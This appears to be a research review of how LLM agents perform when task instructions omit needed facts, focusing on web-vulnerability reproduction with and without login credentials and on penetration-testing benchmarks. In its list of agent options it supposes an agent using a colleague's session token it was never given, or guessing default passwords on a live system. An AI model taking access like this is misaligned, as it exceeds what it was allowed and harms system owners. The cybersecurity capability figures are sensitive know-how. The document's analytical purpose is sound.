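# How LLM agents perform when their instructions leave out information they need

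## What an agent is told and what can be missing

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a browser. People use agents to repair code, prepare reports, book travel and test software for security flaws, and the instructions they give often leave out something the work depends on. For example, a company might receive a report that one of its web applications passes text from a search box to the database unchecked, which could let an attacker read private records. The company asks an agent to confirm that the flaw is real. The agent needs to log in to reach the search box, but nobody has given it an account.

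To confirm the flaw, the agent has to write a small program that sends harmful text to the search box and checks whether private records come back. It can write that program from the report alone, and the program may well run without an error. But the server sends the login page to any visitor who has not logged in, so the harmful text never reaches the database and the run doesn't show whether the flaw exists. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, tested agents on this kind of job with and without login details. They record whether the agent's test runs and, separately, the trigger rate, which is the share of cases in which the test sets off the vulnerability.

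The agent in this example lacks a credential, a secret that proves identity to a system, such as a password or session token. A session token is a string that a server issues after a login and then accepts in place of the password.

### Agent, harness and guidance

The model only reads and writes text. A piece of software called the harness assembles what the model reads (its context), carries out the tool calls the model writes, adds the results to the context and decides when to stop. In the login case, the model writes a command that requests the search page, the harness runs it and adds the server's reply to the context, and the model reads the reply and writes the next command. Anyone who scores an agent is scoring the model and harness together, as Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

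The harness also affects whether the model has the information it needs. A fact the user supplied at the start doesn't help if the harness has dropped it from the context by the time the model needs it. And an agent can ask a person a question mid-task only if the harness can deliver the question and return the reply.

Task guidance is everything people tell the agent about the task: the request, background facts, access details, hints and limits. The prompts Liu and colleagues wrote contain the type and description of the flaw, the folder with the application's code, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and rules on which files the agent may touch. Some guidance is outside the request, in the name and short description of each tool. An agent can learn which figures to use from a description like "reads the final sales figures", just as it could if the manager said so. An experimenter who wants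 to withhold a fact has to remove it from all these places.

### Underspecification

A task is underspecified when its guidance does not settle something the agent needs in order to do what the person intended. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a method for removing facts from tasks, give the example of a request to find all users between the ages of 18 and 34. Without the ages, the request becomes "find all users", which is clear but has a different meaning. An agent that returns every user has followed the instructions, and only the person who wanted the younger users knows that a fact is missing. Pu and colleagues treat such cases as new tasks and exclude them from their tests.

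A request can omit a fact that any competent reader would fill in, so not every omission leaves out something the agent needs. To test whether a missing fact is needed, Pu and colleagues run agents several times on the task without it. They call the omission outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed and the end results vary, and benign if the agents infer the fact and succeed every time. The label therefore depends partly on which agents are tested, since an omission that makes one model fail could be harmless for a better one.

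The scheme used here for what can be unclear comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, a set of test tasks with information removed. It has three parts:

- the goal, meaning the result and what counts as finished;
- the context, meaning the files, sources and access details the agent needs to produce that result;
- the limits (Huang and colleagues write "constraints"), meaning what the agent may open, change or do, and whose approval it needs.

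Each part can be missing, which means absent, or ambiguous, which means present but open to more than one reasonable reading. Suppose a manager wants an agent to prepare a sales report:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write a one-page summary of March sales by region." | "Write something useful about March sales." | "Here are the March sales figures." |
| Context | "Use the final spreadsheet in the finance folder." | "Use the latest spreadsheet", when two files could be the latest | No word on where the figures are |
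| Limits | "Do not open the payroll folder." | "Do not open anything sensitive", when it is unclear whether payroll counts | No word on the payroll folder |

An agent can notice some of these gaps much more easily than others. If the manager names no spreadsheet, the agent has to find one before it can start, so the gap is hard to miss. If the manager forgets to mention the payroll folder, the agent can open it like any other folder and finish the report without seeing an error message. An ambiguous instruction at least gives the agent a sentence to examine, but the agent may settle on one reading without noticing the other.

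Other researchers define these categories differently, which matters when comparing their results. Pu and colleagues use "constraint" for thresholds and criteria, such as what makes someone a "top" customer, and split context into inputs (which file, which system) and background knowledge (which team is "the team"). They also use "underspecification" only for missing information and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adds contradictory information, which for most purposes is an ambiguity with both readings written down. One example is a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

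### Who has the answer

An agent can find some missing information by searching, but only a person can supply the rest. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a purchasing manager whose agent lacks a specification for an order. The records of earlier orders may contain it, or the manager may have to supply it. Similarly, a coding agent that is unsure how a feature should behave may find the answer in the existing tests, or may find nothing because the developer never wrote it down. The agent usually cannot know in advance whether a search will find the answer, but each search that finds nothing makes it more likely that only the person has it.

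A missing password can be either sort of gap. Some applications come with a default administrator account whose password is in the installation script, and some let any visitor register. An agent with the source code can log in to these without being given a password. But if an administrator issues every account by hand and keeps the passwords elsewhere, the agent can't find one by reading the code.

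A missing login is a gap in context and often also a gap in limits, since the agent hasn't been told how to get in or which ways of getting in are acceptable. For example, an agent may find a colleague's session token in a log file and be able to use it to access the server, but not know whether it is allowed to.

Faced with the login page, the agent has roughly five options:

- Search the source code, documentation and configuration files for an account that the company set up for testing.
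- Assume something and carry on, for example by trying "admin" as both name and password.
- Ask. An explicit question to a person for information or permission is a clarification request. A model checking its own work does not count as one.
- Stop, and report that it could not test the flaw because it had no account.
- Take something it was not given, such as the colleague's token.

An agent can ask for missing information and also search for it. In the model that Wang and colleagues study, an agent that has sent a question can keep searching for the answer or work on parts of the task that do not depend on it. If the agent finds the answer first, it withdraws the question.

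Whether an agent is filling in a missing detail or taking access it wasn't given depends on the setting. Trying a default password is an ordinary guess on a test copy that the company built for the purpose, but on a live system full of customer data it is an attempted break-in unless someone with authority has allowed it.

### How researchers count

Suppose agents solve 50% of a set of tasks with full guidance and 25% when one fact is left out. That is a drop of 25 percentage points and a relative drop of half. A fall from 8% to 4% is also a relative drop of half, but only 4 percentage points. "Performance fell by a third" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of drop the writer means. The size of the test also matters, because in a test of twelve tasks, one task changes the score by more than eight percentage points.

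For tasks with limits, Huang and colleagues score each run on completion (whether the agent finished the work) and compliance (whether it respected the intended limits). A run succeeds only if it meets both criteria. If an agent finishes the work in 8 of 10 runs and respects the limits in 7 of 10, its success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how many runs fail on both measures.

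Task completion has to be judged by what happened, not by what the agent says it did. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say in its last message that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If an agent stops to ask a necessary question and gets no reply, the task counts as incomplete, even though asking may have been right.

Huang and colleagues judge compliance against the limits of the original task, including limits the agent never saw, so an agent can fail compliance without disobeying any instruction it received. This is a defensible way to measure harm, since the payroll data is exposed whether or not the agent knew about the limit, but it is poor evidence of whether the agent would have kept to the limit had it known.

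Agents also vary from run to run, so researchers repeat each task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *τ-bench*, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

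where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to pick b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a.

If an agent solves a task in one of three runs, pass@1 and pass^1 are both 1/3. For k = 2, there are three possible pairs of runs. Two pairs contain the successful run, so pass@2 is 2/3, and no pair contains two successes, so pass^2 is 0. For k = 3, the only choice is all three runs, so pass@3 is 100% and pass^3 is 0%. These estimates are rough because three runs of one task are very little data. If the true chance of success were one in three on every run, at least one of three independent runs would succeed about 70% of the time, and all three would succeed about 4% of the time. Researchers therefore average the estimates over many tasks.

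An average success rate doesn't distinguish erratic agents from steady ones. Huang and colleagues compare an agent that solves each task in one of three runs with an agent that solves a third of the tasks every time and the rest never. Both average 33%. The erratic agent scores 100% on pass@3 (at least one success in three runs) and 0% on pass^3 (success in all three), while the steady one scores 33% on both. Someone who delegates a job once gets a single run, so pass@3 overstates the erratic agent's chance of success.

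The formulas assume that runs do not affect each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that earlier attempts must leave the outside state unchanged for later ones. A run that registers a new account, or locks an existing one by guessing passwords, breaks this condition unless the experimenter resets the application before the next run.

### What each kind of study can show

In the simplest experiments, agents attempt the same task with and without some piece of information. If nothing else changes, the difference in success measures how much the information helped those agents on those tasks. In security research, the agent gets the published description of a vulnerability in the one-day condition and no information about it in the zero-day condition. These experiments don't measure how often real users leave such information out, and they tend to overstate the loss when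 a user is available to answer the agent's questions.

Other experiments let the agent ask questions. Trinh and colleagues run each task with full information, with information withheld, and with information withheld but a tool for asking questions, to measure how much of the lost performance the agent recovers by asking. The answers usually come from a simulated user, a language model that is given the withheld information. The simulated user of Pu and colleagues answers only questions about the removed facts and otherwise leaves the agent to use its best judgment. Real people take longer to reply and sometimes do not know the answer, so asking probably helps less in practice than in these experiments.

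Theoretical studies work out when an agent should ask a question. They calculate the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns a fact before acting. If an agent would pick the wrong spreadsheet one time in four, and each mistake leads to an hour of rework, then learning which file is right saves 15 minutes on average. Asking is worthwhile if it takes less than 15 minutes of everyone's combined time. These results don't show how current agents behave, and they are only as reliable as their assumptions. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume that the agent system has estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and that the person always answers correctly.

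Researchers can study how people actually brief agents by looking at records of real work, such as logs of when users step in to clarify or correct. These records contain real gaps in instructions and answers from real users, but they don't compare the same job with and without the missing fact. People may write longer instructions for harder jobs, or step in more often when a job is already going wrong, and either habit could make good guidance look useless or even harmful.

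## Reproducing web vulnerabilities with and without login details

In October 2025, Liu and colleagues ran a small experiment on the effect of missing login details, as part of a larger benchmark. The benchmark contains 80 real vulnerabilities in web software, each listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws. To reproduce one, an agent has to get the vulnerable version of the software running and show that the flaw does what the CVE entry describes. Security teams do the same work by hand to check whether a reported flaw is real and whether a patch fixes it.

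### The benchmark

Liu and colleagues began with 20 agents: eight for software engineering, eight for security work and four for general use. They tried each one on three vulnerabilities, rated it on 16 criteria (such as whether it could manage a login session) and kept the best three. These were OpenHands and SWE-agent, which are coding agents, and CAI, a framework for security testing. They ran each agent with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, for nine combinations.

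The benchmark has four tasks, and the agent starts with different information in each:

- To set up the software, the agent gets only the source code and has to build a working copy.
- To locate the flaw, it gets the catalogue description, the source code and a running copy.
- To write a test, it gets the exact file and line of the flaw.
- To reproduce the flaw end to end, it gets the source code and the description and does everything else itself.

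Each run had a 60-minute time limit and a budget of $2 for a single stage or $5 for the full job. Liu and colleagues restricted the agents to the command line, banning browsers to keep the comparison fair. People checked by hand whether each test had triggered the flaw.

OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the full job. It reproduced 18 of the 80 flaws (22.5%) with three attempts and 8 (10%) with one. CAI with Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, reproducing 10% and 3.8% respectively.

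Success depended heavily on the kind of flaw. The best combination reproduced 63% of the prototype-pollution flaws, which in this benchmark are in JavaScript libraries and need little more than an installation. It reproduced none of the SQL injection flaws, the type in the earlier search-box example. Liu and colleagues say the agents failed because they struggled to set up applications that depend on a database and could not get past the login.

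### Tests that run but do not trigger the flaw

When the agents only had to write a test, between 25% and 70% of the tests ran without an error, depending on the combination, but only 8.8% to 21.3% triggered the flaw. Liu and colleagues call this gap the main bottleneck. A missing login, as in the search-box example, or a server with no data can cause it.

The paper defines the trigger rate as a share of the tests that ran, but its figures only make sense as shares of all 80 cases. For example, it reports a 10% trigger rate for OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 42 tests that ran. Ten percent of 42 is 4.2, which can't be a count of tests, while 10% of 80 is 8.

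The gap between tests that ran and tests that triggered the flaw varies a lot between combinations of agent and model. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 56 tests that ran, and 17 of those (30%) triggered the flaw. CAI with GPT-4.1 wrote only 20 tests that ran, but 16 of those (80%) triggered it. Out of 80, the two combinations have almost the same trigger rate (21% and 20%). CAI mostly failed to produce a working program, while OpenHands produced many working programs that didn't trigger the flaw. So the share of tests that run is a poor indicator of how close an agent is to reproducing the flaw.

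Liu and colleagues ran the three agents on ten vulnerabilities with and without the model's extended reasoning. Reasoning helped some agents set up the software and find the vulnerable file, but no agent triggered more vulnerabilities with it. Ten cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result is what one would expect if the agents lacked information they could not work out by reasoning.

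### Three levels of help with the login

For the authentication experiment, Liu and colleagues took 12 SQL injection vulnerabilities and varied the help the agent got. In the first condition, they supplied a login token, so the agent could send requests as a logged-in user. In the second, the prompt told the agent to log in itself. In the third, the agent got no help with authentication. The table gives the trigger rates, with the number of cases out of 12 that each percentage implies.

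| Agent | Model | Token supplied | Told to log in | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% (8) | 50% (6) | 8% (1) |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% (7) | 42% (5) | 8% (1) |
| OpenHands | GPT-4.1 | 50% (6) | 33% (4) | 0% (0) |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% (7) | 33% (4) | 8% (1) |
| SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% (6) | 25% (3) | 0% (0) |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 42% (5) | 17% (2) | 0% (0) |
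| CAI | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% (6) | 25% (3) | 0% (0) |
| CAI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% (5) | 17% (2) | 0% (0) |
| CAI | GPT-4.1 | 33% (4) | 8% (1) | 0% (0) |
| **All nine** | | **50.0% (54 of 108)** | **27.8% (30 of 108)** | **2.8% (3 of 108)** |

Nine combinations on 12 cases make 108 attempts per condition. The agents succeeded in about 54 of them with a token, 30 when they had to log in themselves and 3 with no help. These counts are approximate because Liu and colleagues publish only rounded percentages. They also say they ran every experiment three times and averaged the results, but the table seems to count each case once, as triggered or not. All 27 percentages match a whole number of cases out of 12, while averages over three runs would often fall in between (25 successes in 36 runs is 69%, which is between 8 and 9 cases out of 12).

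The three conditions are hard to interpret because the description of the experiment does not specify whether the agents in the second condition received a user name and password or only the instruction to log in.

If the agents did receive a username and password, the fall from 54 to 30 would reflect how well they log in from the command line, where they have to fetch the form, submit it correctly and keep the session token for later requests. The fall from 30 to 3 would be the effect of having no account.

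If the agents received only the instruction, they had to find or create an account, and they did so in at least 30 attempts. In that case, the 27 extra successes over the third condition came from telling the agents that the test requires a login. Agents in the third condition could have found the same accounts but mostly didn't, which would mean they failed less because they lacked login details than because they didn't realise they needed to log in.

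The fall from 54 successes to 3 doesn't depend on this question. It measures the loss when an agent gets neither a token nor any mention of the login, a drop of 47 percentage points, or 94% in relative terms. Three combinations had one success each. All three successes may be on the same case, perhaps an application where the vulnerable page is open to everyone.

### The reported drop of 33%

Liu and colleagues report that performance fell by an average of 33.3% when agents had to log in themselves, which their abstract rounds to "over 33%". This figure doesn't match their table, where the average falls from 50.0% to 27.8%, a drop of 22 percentage points, or 44% in relative terms. Averaging the relative drops of the nine rows instead gives 47%.

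The text also gives a success rate of 25% to 50% for agents that log in themselves, but the table includes rates as low as 8%. The three rows for Claude Sonnet 4 range from 25% to 50%, so the sentence may describe only that model. But the relative drop for those rows is 38%, which doesn't explain the 33.3% figure either. Only OpenHands with GPT-4.1 has a relative drop of exactly a third. The discrepancy is unexplained, and quoting the 33.3% figure would understate the relative loss shown in the published table.

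The 33% drop comes from the milder of the two comparisons. In the table, the agent keeps about a twentieth of its performance when it has no login details. A reader who takes "incomplete authentication information" to mean no login details would expect it to keep about two thirds.

### How much 12 cases can show

With 12 cases, the individual percentages are very rough. An approximate 95% interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, the intervals are:

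- 39% to 86% with a token (8 of 12);
- 25% to 75% when the agent logs in itself (6 of 12);
- 1% to 35% with no help (1 of 12).

The first and third intervals don't overlap. The agent also faced the same 12 cases each time, so we can compare the results case by case. At least seven cases that worked with the token failed without it, and at most one went the other way. If the token made no difference, a case that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur only about 4% of the time. So even this one row is fair evidence that help with the login matters.

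The same row is not enough to show that a token works better than logging in. The scores of 8 and 6 may differ by only two cases, and two cases would both favor the same method half the time by chance.

All nine rows show a drop between these two conditions, so bad luck in individual runs is an unlikely explanation. But the rows are not independent, because every combination worked on the same 12 applications, and each row drops by a similar amount, two or three cases. If three of the applications have an awkward login, for example one that requires a code from an earlier page, every agent could fail on those three, and they would account for the whole 22-point drop. Another set of 12 applications might include one such login, or eight. The results are therefore fair evidence about these applications but much weaker evidence about web applications in general.

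### The same flaws in the main benchmark

The main benchmark's percentages for SQL injection also fit 12 cases, so the authentication experiment probably used the same ones, and the results can be roughly compared. In the main benchmark, none of the tests that OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for SQL injection triggered the flaw. In the authentication experiment, the same agent and model reached 67% when given a token.

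The missing login does not explain all the failures in the main benchmark. Only three of the 12 SQL injection tests there (25%) ran without an error, so at most three could have triggered the flaw even with a perfect login, and eight did so in the authentication experiment. The result with no help, 1 case in 12, is close to the main benchmark's 0 in 12, which suggests that the missing login was still one of the causes.

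Something else must have improved along with the login. The token may have caused this indirectly, since a test that expects search results but receives a login page could crash and be counted as a test that did not run. Or Liu and colleagues may have given the agents a better working copy of the application in the authentication experiment. The cause is unclear from the published description, so the rise from 8% to 67% within the authentication table is a better measure of the token's effect than the jump from 0% to 67%.

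The 67% is also a trigger rate, not an end-to-end success rate. An agent needs a working copy of the application before it can use a token to log in, and in the main benchmark the same combination built one for only 8% of the SQL injection cases, or one in 12.

### The browser ban, the type of flaw and the models

The browser ban probably worsens the results in the second condition. Many login pages rely on scripts that run in the browser, and an agent on the command line has to imitate them. An agent with a token can skip the login page, so the ban affects it much less. Liu and colleagues go further, writing that agents without a browser cannot perform logins as human users do. This is too strong, since their table shows that such agents triggered the flaw in 30 of 108 attempts in which they had to log in themselves.

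A browser alone might not help much. *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026) studied agents that reproduce ordinary faults in web interfaces, rather than security flaws. One of the comparison agents could operate live pages, but it was less reliable than an agent that first reconstructed the situation in the bug report and prepared the necessary files. Reproducing web vulnerabilities involves a similar difficulty, because an agent that can use a browser to fill in a login form still needs the login details.

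Liu and colleagues ran this comparison only on SQL injection, the type on which the agents did worst, so the drop in the table can't be applied to the other 68 vulnerabilities in the benchmark. The loss could be smaller or larger for other types. Withholding an account would make no difference for a flaw in a library that runs without a server, because no account is needed. Some access-control flaws need two accounts, because the test has to show that one user can open another user's record, so a single token would not be enough.

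Newer models have since replaced all three models in the experiment, and agents have become much better at attacking web applications. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five existing systems on 104 web security exercises. The systems completed 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues' own agent completed up to 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. These practice exercises have known solutions, so they are easier in some ways than real applications, but the absolute success rates in the 2025 table are clearly out of date.

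The drop may have shrunk as well, though this is less clear. There is a hint of it in the table, where the strongest combination lost two of its eight successes when it had to log in itself, and the weakest lost three of its four. If an application has a default account or a registration page, a better agent might find it without being prompted, and a missing login would then make little difference.

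Agents can also lose credentials they already have. Deng and colleagues reviewed the records of 200 failed attempts and attributed 18% of the failures to forgetting. In these, the agent found credentials early on but no longer had them in its context when it tried the attack, so it had to search for them again or failed to log in. This happened with the five existing systems. The new agent stores such facts outside the model's context. An agent could lose a token from the user's first message in the same way.

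### Studies from 2026

Several later studies are similar to the authentication experiment but don't repeat it. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026), which has the same lead authors as that experiment, introduces a new agent and compares it with OpenHands and CAI, all running on the newer model DeepSeek-V3.2. OpenHands reproduced 56% of 387 flaws in JavaScript packages, and CAI reproduced 72%. On 230 flaws in software written in three languages, they reproduced 22% and 34%. CAI had done worse than OpenHands on the full job in 2025, so the ranking of agents depends on the test. The results don't compare runs with and without a login, and many flaws in JavaScript packages can be reproduced without one.

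Research on penetration testing (authorised simulated attacks) usually fixes the tester's level of access in advance. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. A white-box tester has the source code and design documents, a black-box tester starts with no inside knowledge, and a grey-box tester has some, often to imitate an insider with a legitimate account. Liu and colleagues did something close to running the same agent as a black-box tester and then with an account. But Peng and colleagues compare their 15 systems only as black-box testers. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies whether the agent knows which flaw to attack, which is a different kind of help from login details.

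The most closely related system is TAILOR, presented in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026). The paper cites the 2025 finding about missing authentication information, and TAILOR is designed to address it. For web vulnerabilities, TAILOR adds a stage before the attack. A model reads the vulnerability description and works out what has to exist first, such as two users with different rights and a record that belongs to one of them. An agent then creates the accounts, logs in and checks the credentials. The agent that writes the attack starts with working sessions, so it doesn't have to handle the login. It can also use a browser when the vulnerability requires one.

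With Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAILOR reproduced 93 of 157 web vulnerabilities end to end (59%), with up to three attempts and $10 for each. It did well on flaws that typically need accounts, reproducing 11 of 16 in one category of access-control flaws and 6 of 8 in another. The evaluation also included 89 web and non-web vulnerabilities from the tests of an earlier system, which had failed on 79 of them. TAILOR reproduced 34 of those 79.

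These figures can't be compared with the 22.5% from 2025 to measure the value of an account, because the vulnerabilities, model, budget and browser access all differ. He and colleagues ran TAILOR with and without its preparation of web applications, and they report that the preparation reduces failures from missing accounts, sessions and other state. This is the closest comparison to a repeat of the login experiment with a newer model. But the preparation also plans scenarios with several users and chooses between a browser and direct requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credentials.

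TAILOR's failures suggest that agents often face another obstacle before the login. Of the 88 web and non-web vulnerabilities it failed to reproduce, it failed on 52 while building the application, 16 during the attack, and 20 at the final check. If other agents fail in the same way, supplying credentials would help only in the minority of failures where the application was already working.

TAILOR can create accounts because it installs the application itself and controls the server. An agent testing an application run by someone else lacks that control, so TAILOR's success rate may not carry over to such tests.

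## Security tests that vary how much the agent is told

The login experiment withheld one fact, but in other security tests, agents attempt the same target several times with more information each time. An agent might first get only the address of a web application, then a list of the pages that contain flaws, and then the type of each flaw as well. If the success rate jumps once the agent has the list of pages, finding them was an obstacle. If adding the types barely changes the rate, either the agent could already work them out or something else was stopping it.

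The agent gets each hint in addition to the earlier ones, so the gain from a hint measures how much it helps an agent that already has those. The same hint could help more or less by itself.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of practice exercises, uses an older version of this design. It splits each exercise into questions that lead the agent towards the solution. Those questions reveal part of the plan as well as facts, so they are less useful for identifying which fact was missing.

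### Web applications and company networks

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, tested six combinations of model and harness on two kinds of target. (They are a different group from the one that ran the login experiment.) The web tasks cover 110 flaws in 15 real applications, including 36 flaws that the researchers planted. The agent works from outside, without the source code, and has 150 steps. The network tasks use eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, most of them decoys. The agent starts at an entry point and has 500 steps to take control of as many machines as it can. Agents get one of three levels of information:

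| Level | Web tasks | Network tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The entry points |
| 1 | Also the pages that contain flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of flaw on each page | Also specific weaknesses, such as catalogued flaws or the places where passwords have leaked |

The best system was GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. From level 0 to level 2, its average success rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the network tasks.

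For each level, the tables below give two percentages, the average over three runs and the best of three (pass@3). The paper labels both "Pass@3".

Web tasks (average / best of three):

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 / 28.2 | 32.1 / 47.3 | 33.0 / 43.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 / 26.4 | 20.6 / 34.5 | 23.9 / 38.2 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4 / 20.9 | 21.5 / 33.6 | 20.0 / 41.8 |
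| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 / 18.2 | 14.5 / 30.0 | 20.6 / 43.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 / 15.5 | 14.8 / 26.4 | 14.8 / 25.5 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0 / 8.2 | 12.1 / 18.2 | 10.0 / 17.3 |

Network tasks (average / best of three):

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 / 43.9 | 32.5 / 43.9 | 46.3 / 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0 / 22.0 | 10.6 / 22.0 | 30.1 / 41.5 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0 / 19.5 | 13.0 / 26.8 | 17.9 / 24.4 |
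| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2 / 19.5 | 10.6 / 14.6 | 16.2 / 34.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4 / 19.5 | 10.6 / 19.5 | 14.7 / 26.8 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7 / 12.2 | 6.5 / 9.8 | 13.0 / 22.0 |

On the web tasks, the best-of-three score rose by an average of 12.1 percentage points when the agents learned which pages had flaws, and by another 3.3 when they learned the types of flaw. On the network tasks, giving them the map added 0.0 points, and then telling them the specific weaknesses added 13.4. The single-run averages followed the same pattern. They rose by 8.9 and then 1.1 points on the web tasks, and fell by 0.9 and then rose by 9.1 on the network tasks.

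### Where the agents got stuck

The web results suggest that agents often failed because they never reached the page with the flaw. Liu, Dai and colleagues found more evidence for this when they counted the interactions between the application's start page and each flaw. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away and 11% of those six away. The researchers write that naming the pages raised success by as much as 21.81 points, but the largest rise in their tables is 19.1.

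Part of the gain probably comes from the agent also learning from the list of pages which flaws count. Agents that had only the address sometimes found real flaws that were not among the 110, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, and got no credit for them. An agent with the list doesn't spend steps on such flaws.

Even when the prompt gave the page and type of each flaw, GPT-5.5 failed to exploit two thirds of the flaws in an average run. It may have lacked the necessary skill, an account, or both. The prompt template contains no login details at any level, and some flaws are in parts of the applications that only administrators can open. The failure analysis doesn't separate these causes.

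Telling the agent the type of flaw helped some models and not others. In the best-of-three scores, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 13.6 percentage points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.6. That loss is four flaws out of 110 and could easily be chance, since GPT-5.5's results varied between runs. Of the 31 flaws it found across three runs at level 0, it found only 17 in more than one run.

On the network tasks, the map produced no gain on average, with one improvement, two declines and three ties. The percentages are consistent with 41 scored targets, so each target would be worth 2.4 percentage points. The researchers excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue, so its scores are less reliable than the others.

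Liu, Dai and colleagues explain that an agent with a map still has to work out which machines are vulnerable and how to get from one to the next. That seems right, but the map may help once the agent knows the weaknesses. No run supplied the weaknesses without the map, so the 13.4 points measure what the weaknesses add for an agent that already has a map.

Some of those points may come from help with credentials, because level 2 hints can include where a password has leaked. In one network, the agents took over a company's internal wiki that held the login for its code repository. They didn't search it thoroughly, so they never found the login and got no further. No system solved this case at level 0, and neither did Deng and colleagues' penetration-testing agent.

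### From source code to the finished repair

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, used four levels of information on a much larger set of tasks. It contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source projects, mostly errors in how a program handles memory. The agent has to write an input file that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired version. The levels are:

- Level 0: the source code of the vulnerable version.
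- Level 1: also a short description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words.
- Level 2: also the record of a crash that the flaw caused, which shows where in the code the program failed.
- Level 3: also the repair and the source code of the repaired version.

OpenHands with GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of tasks at level 0 and on 9.4% (141 of 1,507) at level 1. Wang, Shi and colleagues report that giving the agent the crash record and the repair raised its success rate well above the level 1 rate.

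The level 0 score probably understates what the agent can find. An agent given only the source code may find a flaw other than the intended one. If the repaired version still has that flaw, the agent's input crashes both versions and the task counts as failed, even though the flaw is real. The description helps the agent exploit a flaw, but it also identifies the flaw the scorers want.

Agents have since become far better at these tasks. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, ran GLM-5.3 with the Claude Code harness on all 1,507 tasks at level 1, and it passed 85.3%. The best result in the original paper was 22.0%, for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. The 2025 agents were limited to 100 steps, while GLM-5.3 had four hours and no limit on steps. The gap in scores is so large that I don't think these limits explain most of it.

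Higher solve rates also leave less room for further hints to help. An agent that solves 9% of the tasks from a description could in principle gain up to 91 points from a crash record, while one that solves 85% can gain at most 15 points from any extra information. The gains measured with GPT-4.1 are therefore a poor guide to how much the same hints would help a current model. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM report CyberGym scores in their system cards (the documents that describe a new model and its tests), but these scores mean little unless the reader knows which level of information the agent was given.

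For weaker models, missing information may not be the main problem once they have the description. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested twelve configurations of small models that fit on a single graphics card on ten of the tasks at level 1. The agents succeeded in 211 of 360 runs. In almost every run the researchers examined, including failed ones, the agent named the right function and had the right idea of what was wrong. Runs failed when the agent could not turn that idea into a working input, so more detail about the flaw's location would probably have helped little.

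### Descriptions that point to the wrong flaw

The level 1 descriptions come from the notes developers wrote when they repaired each flaw. Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the notes as descriptions, then checked a sample by hand to see whether each description had enough detail to locate the flaw and kept the content of the note. A description can pass both checks and still be wrong if the note itself is wrong or belongs to a different repair.

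Ding and Wu looked for such errors in all 1,507 tasks. They treated the flaw that caused the recorded crash as the intended one, then compared it with the description, the repair and the two versions of the program. A language model judged each task twice, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which its judgments differed. In total, 338 tasks (22.4%) had some inconsistency.

The next table shows GLM-5.3's results for each group. "Passed" uses the normal rule, and "intended flaw" also requires the input to trigger the flaw behind the recorded crash.

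| Problem with the task | Tasks | Passed | Intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| The repaired version still has a flaw that fits the description | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
| The description and the repair both point to another flaw | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Only the repair is wrong | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |

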